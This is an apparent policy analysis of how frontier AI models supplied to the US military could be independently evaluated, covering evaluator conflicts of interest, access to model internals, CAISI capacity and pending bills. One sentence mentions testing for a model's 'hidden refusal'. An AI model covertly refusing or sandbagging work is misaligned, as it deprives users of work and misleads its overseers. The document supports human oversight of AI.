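The White House has given developers of frontier models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic has proposed a similar arrangement in a draft bill that Politico obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators would have to report certain imminent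 dangers to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

That rule would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still hope for more work from the vendor. Suppose an evaluator would earn $5 million in fees over the next five years by keeping a vendor as a client, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client from 10 to 40 per cent. The harsh report then costs the evaluator $1.5 million on average, even though its fee for the current assessment is safe. A public body could remove most of this pressure by collecting the fee from the vendor and choosing the evaluator itself.

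Having the military pay does not fully solve the problem, because the people managing a programme also want it to succeed.

| Who hires the evaluator | Likely pressure | Likely access |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | To keep the vendor's business | The model and its training records, but rarely military data |
| Programme office | To approve a product the office wants | Military data and users; the model's internals only if the vendor agrees |
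| Separate government body | To keep up with releases on a limited budget | Whatever the law or the contract grants |

An evaluator can measure a model's error rates with only an interface, but it needs more access to answer other questions. To look for a hidden refusal, it would want training records and the right to test several versions. To find out whether officers check the model's recommendations, it would need logs from a headquarters, security clearances and permission to work on classified networks. The military can provide those three things itself, but the vendor has to provide access to the model, through the integrator if there is one.

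Companies can easily withdraw or narrow access that they grant voluntarily. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments by AI companies "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

The government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) considered a framework that would require a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. It noted that because there are only about five frontier companies, the government might work faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. But under that framework CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

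The strength of such a requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Suppose that five companies each release a model every three months and that one team needs three months for an evaluation. CAISI would need five teams to cover all 20 releases a year. With only three teams, eight models a year would reach customers without a finished evaluation, even if everyone followed the rules.

### What legislatures can require

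A legislature can bind every vendor, including those that supply the military only through an integrator, and can make the ministry answer questions. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require large AI contractors to report worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon. The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write the regulations. Companies would also have to describe their security practices, disclose who has access to a model's weights and training, and report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery.

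The bill's two sponsors emphasise different dangers. Banks told Vincent that he wanted to stop insider threats and the theft of American technology, while Gillibrand worried that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without guardrails. The bill's stated purpose is to protect the Pentagon from counterintelligence, security and other national security risks, so regulations written under it might require much more detail about a stolen model than about an inaccurate one. The Pentagon would receive the reports and would still need staff who can understand them.

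The bill, which is not law, has a $100 million threshold that could also cause problems. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a $200 million ceiling, but the Pentagon initially committed far less than $100 million. If the regulations counted committed money instead of the ceiling, OpenAI might not have to report under that agreement.

Congress can act more dependably through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the military. The fiscal year 2026 act requires funding for the operational test office, and an accompanying statement covers bills of materials. Both could make a vendor's product easier to examine, though neither prescribes how to build a model.

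Negotiators have agreed the text of the next act, for fiscal year 2027, but both chambers still have to approve it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December. The committee had reported its own version in June, and the House had passed another in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which the office had removed from its website. Other sections cover a repository for test and evaluation, changes to the requirement for an alternative testing pathway, and a pilot of automated tools to secure the data in AI systems. Another would help the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, attract scientists and engineers.

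Congress faced pressure to do more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July on proposed rules for military AI. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called on Congress to use the act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government more deeply in vendors' work than either the Senate bill or the defence acts. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a discussion draft on 2 December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone deploys them, even within the company. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary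 could block a dangerous release. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations for the testing.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would be present during development, when a vendor can still change a model fairly cheaply. The vendor would not choose or pay them, whereas it would choose and pay an auditor. CAISI could also require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in overseeing their AI development. A military buyer with a $200 million contract has no comparable power over a frontier company.

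The draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and its sponsors were still asking for comments when they released the outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, presents the draft as a minimum standard that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations. The government's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, in which time a company that released a model every three months would release about six.

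Even then, an evaluator inside an AI company would see the model but not the targeting software an integrator had built around it. The evaluator might find that the model rarely invents facts, but would not learn that an officer had only 30 seconds to check its answer, or that the database used to produce it was ten years old. The military's own testers would have to test for those problems.
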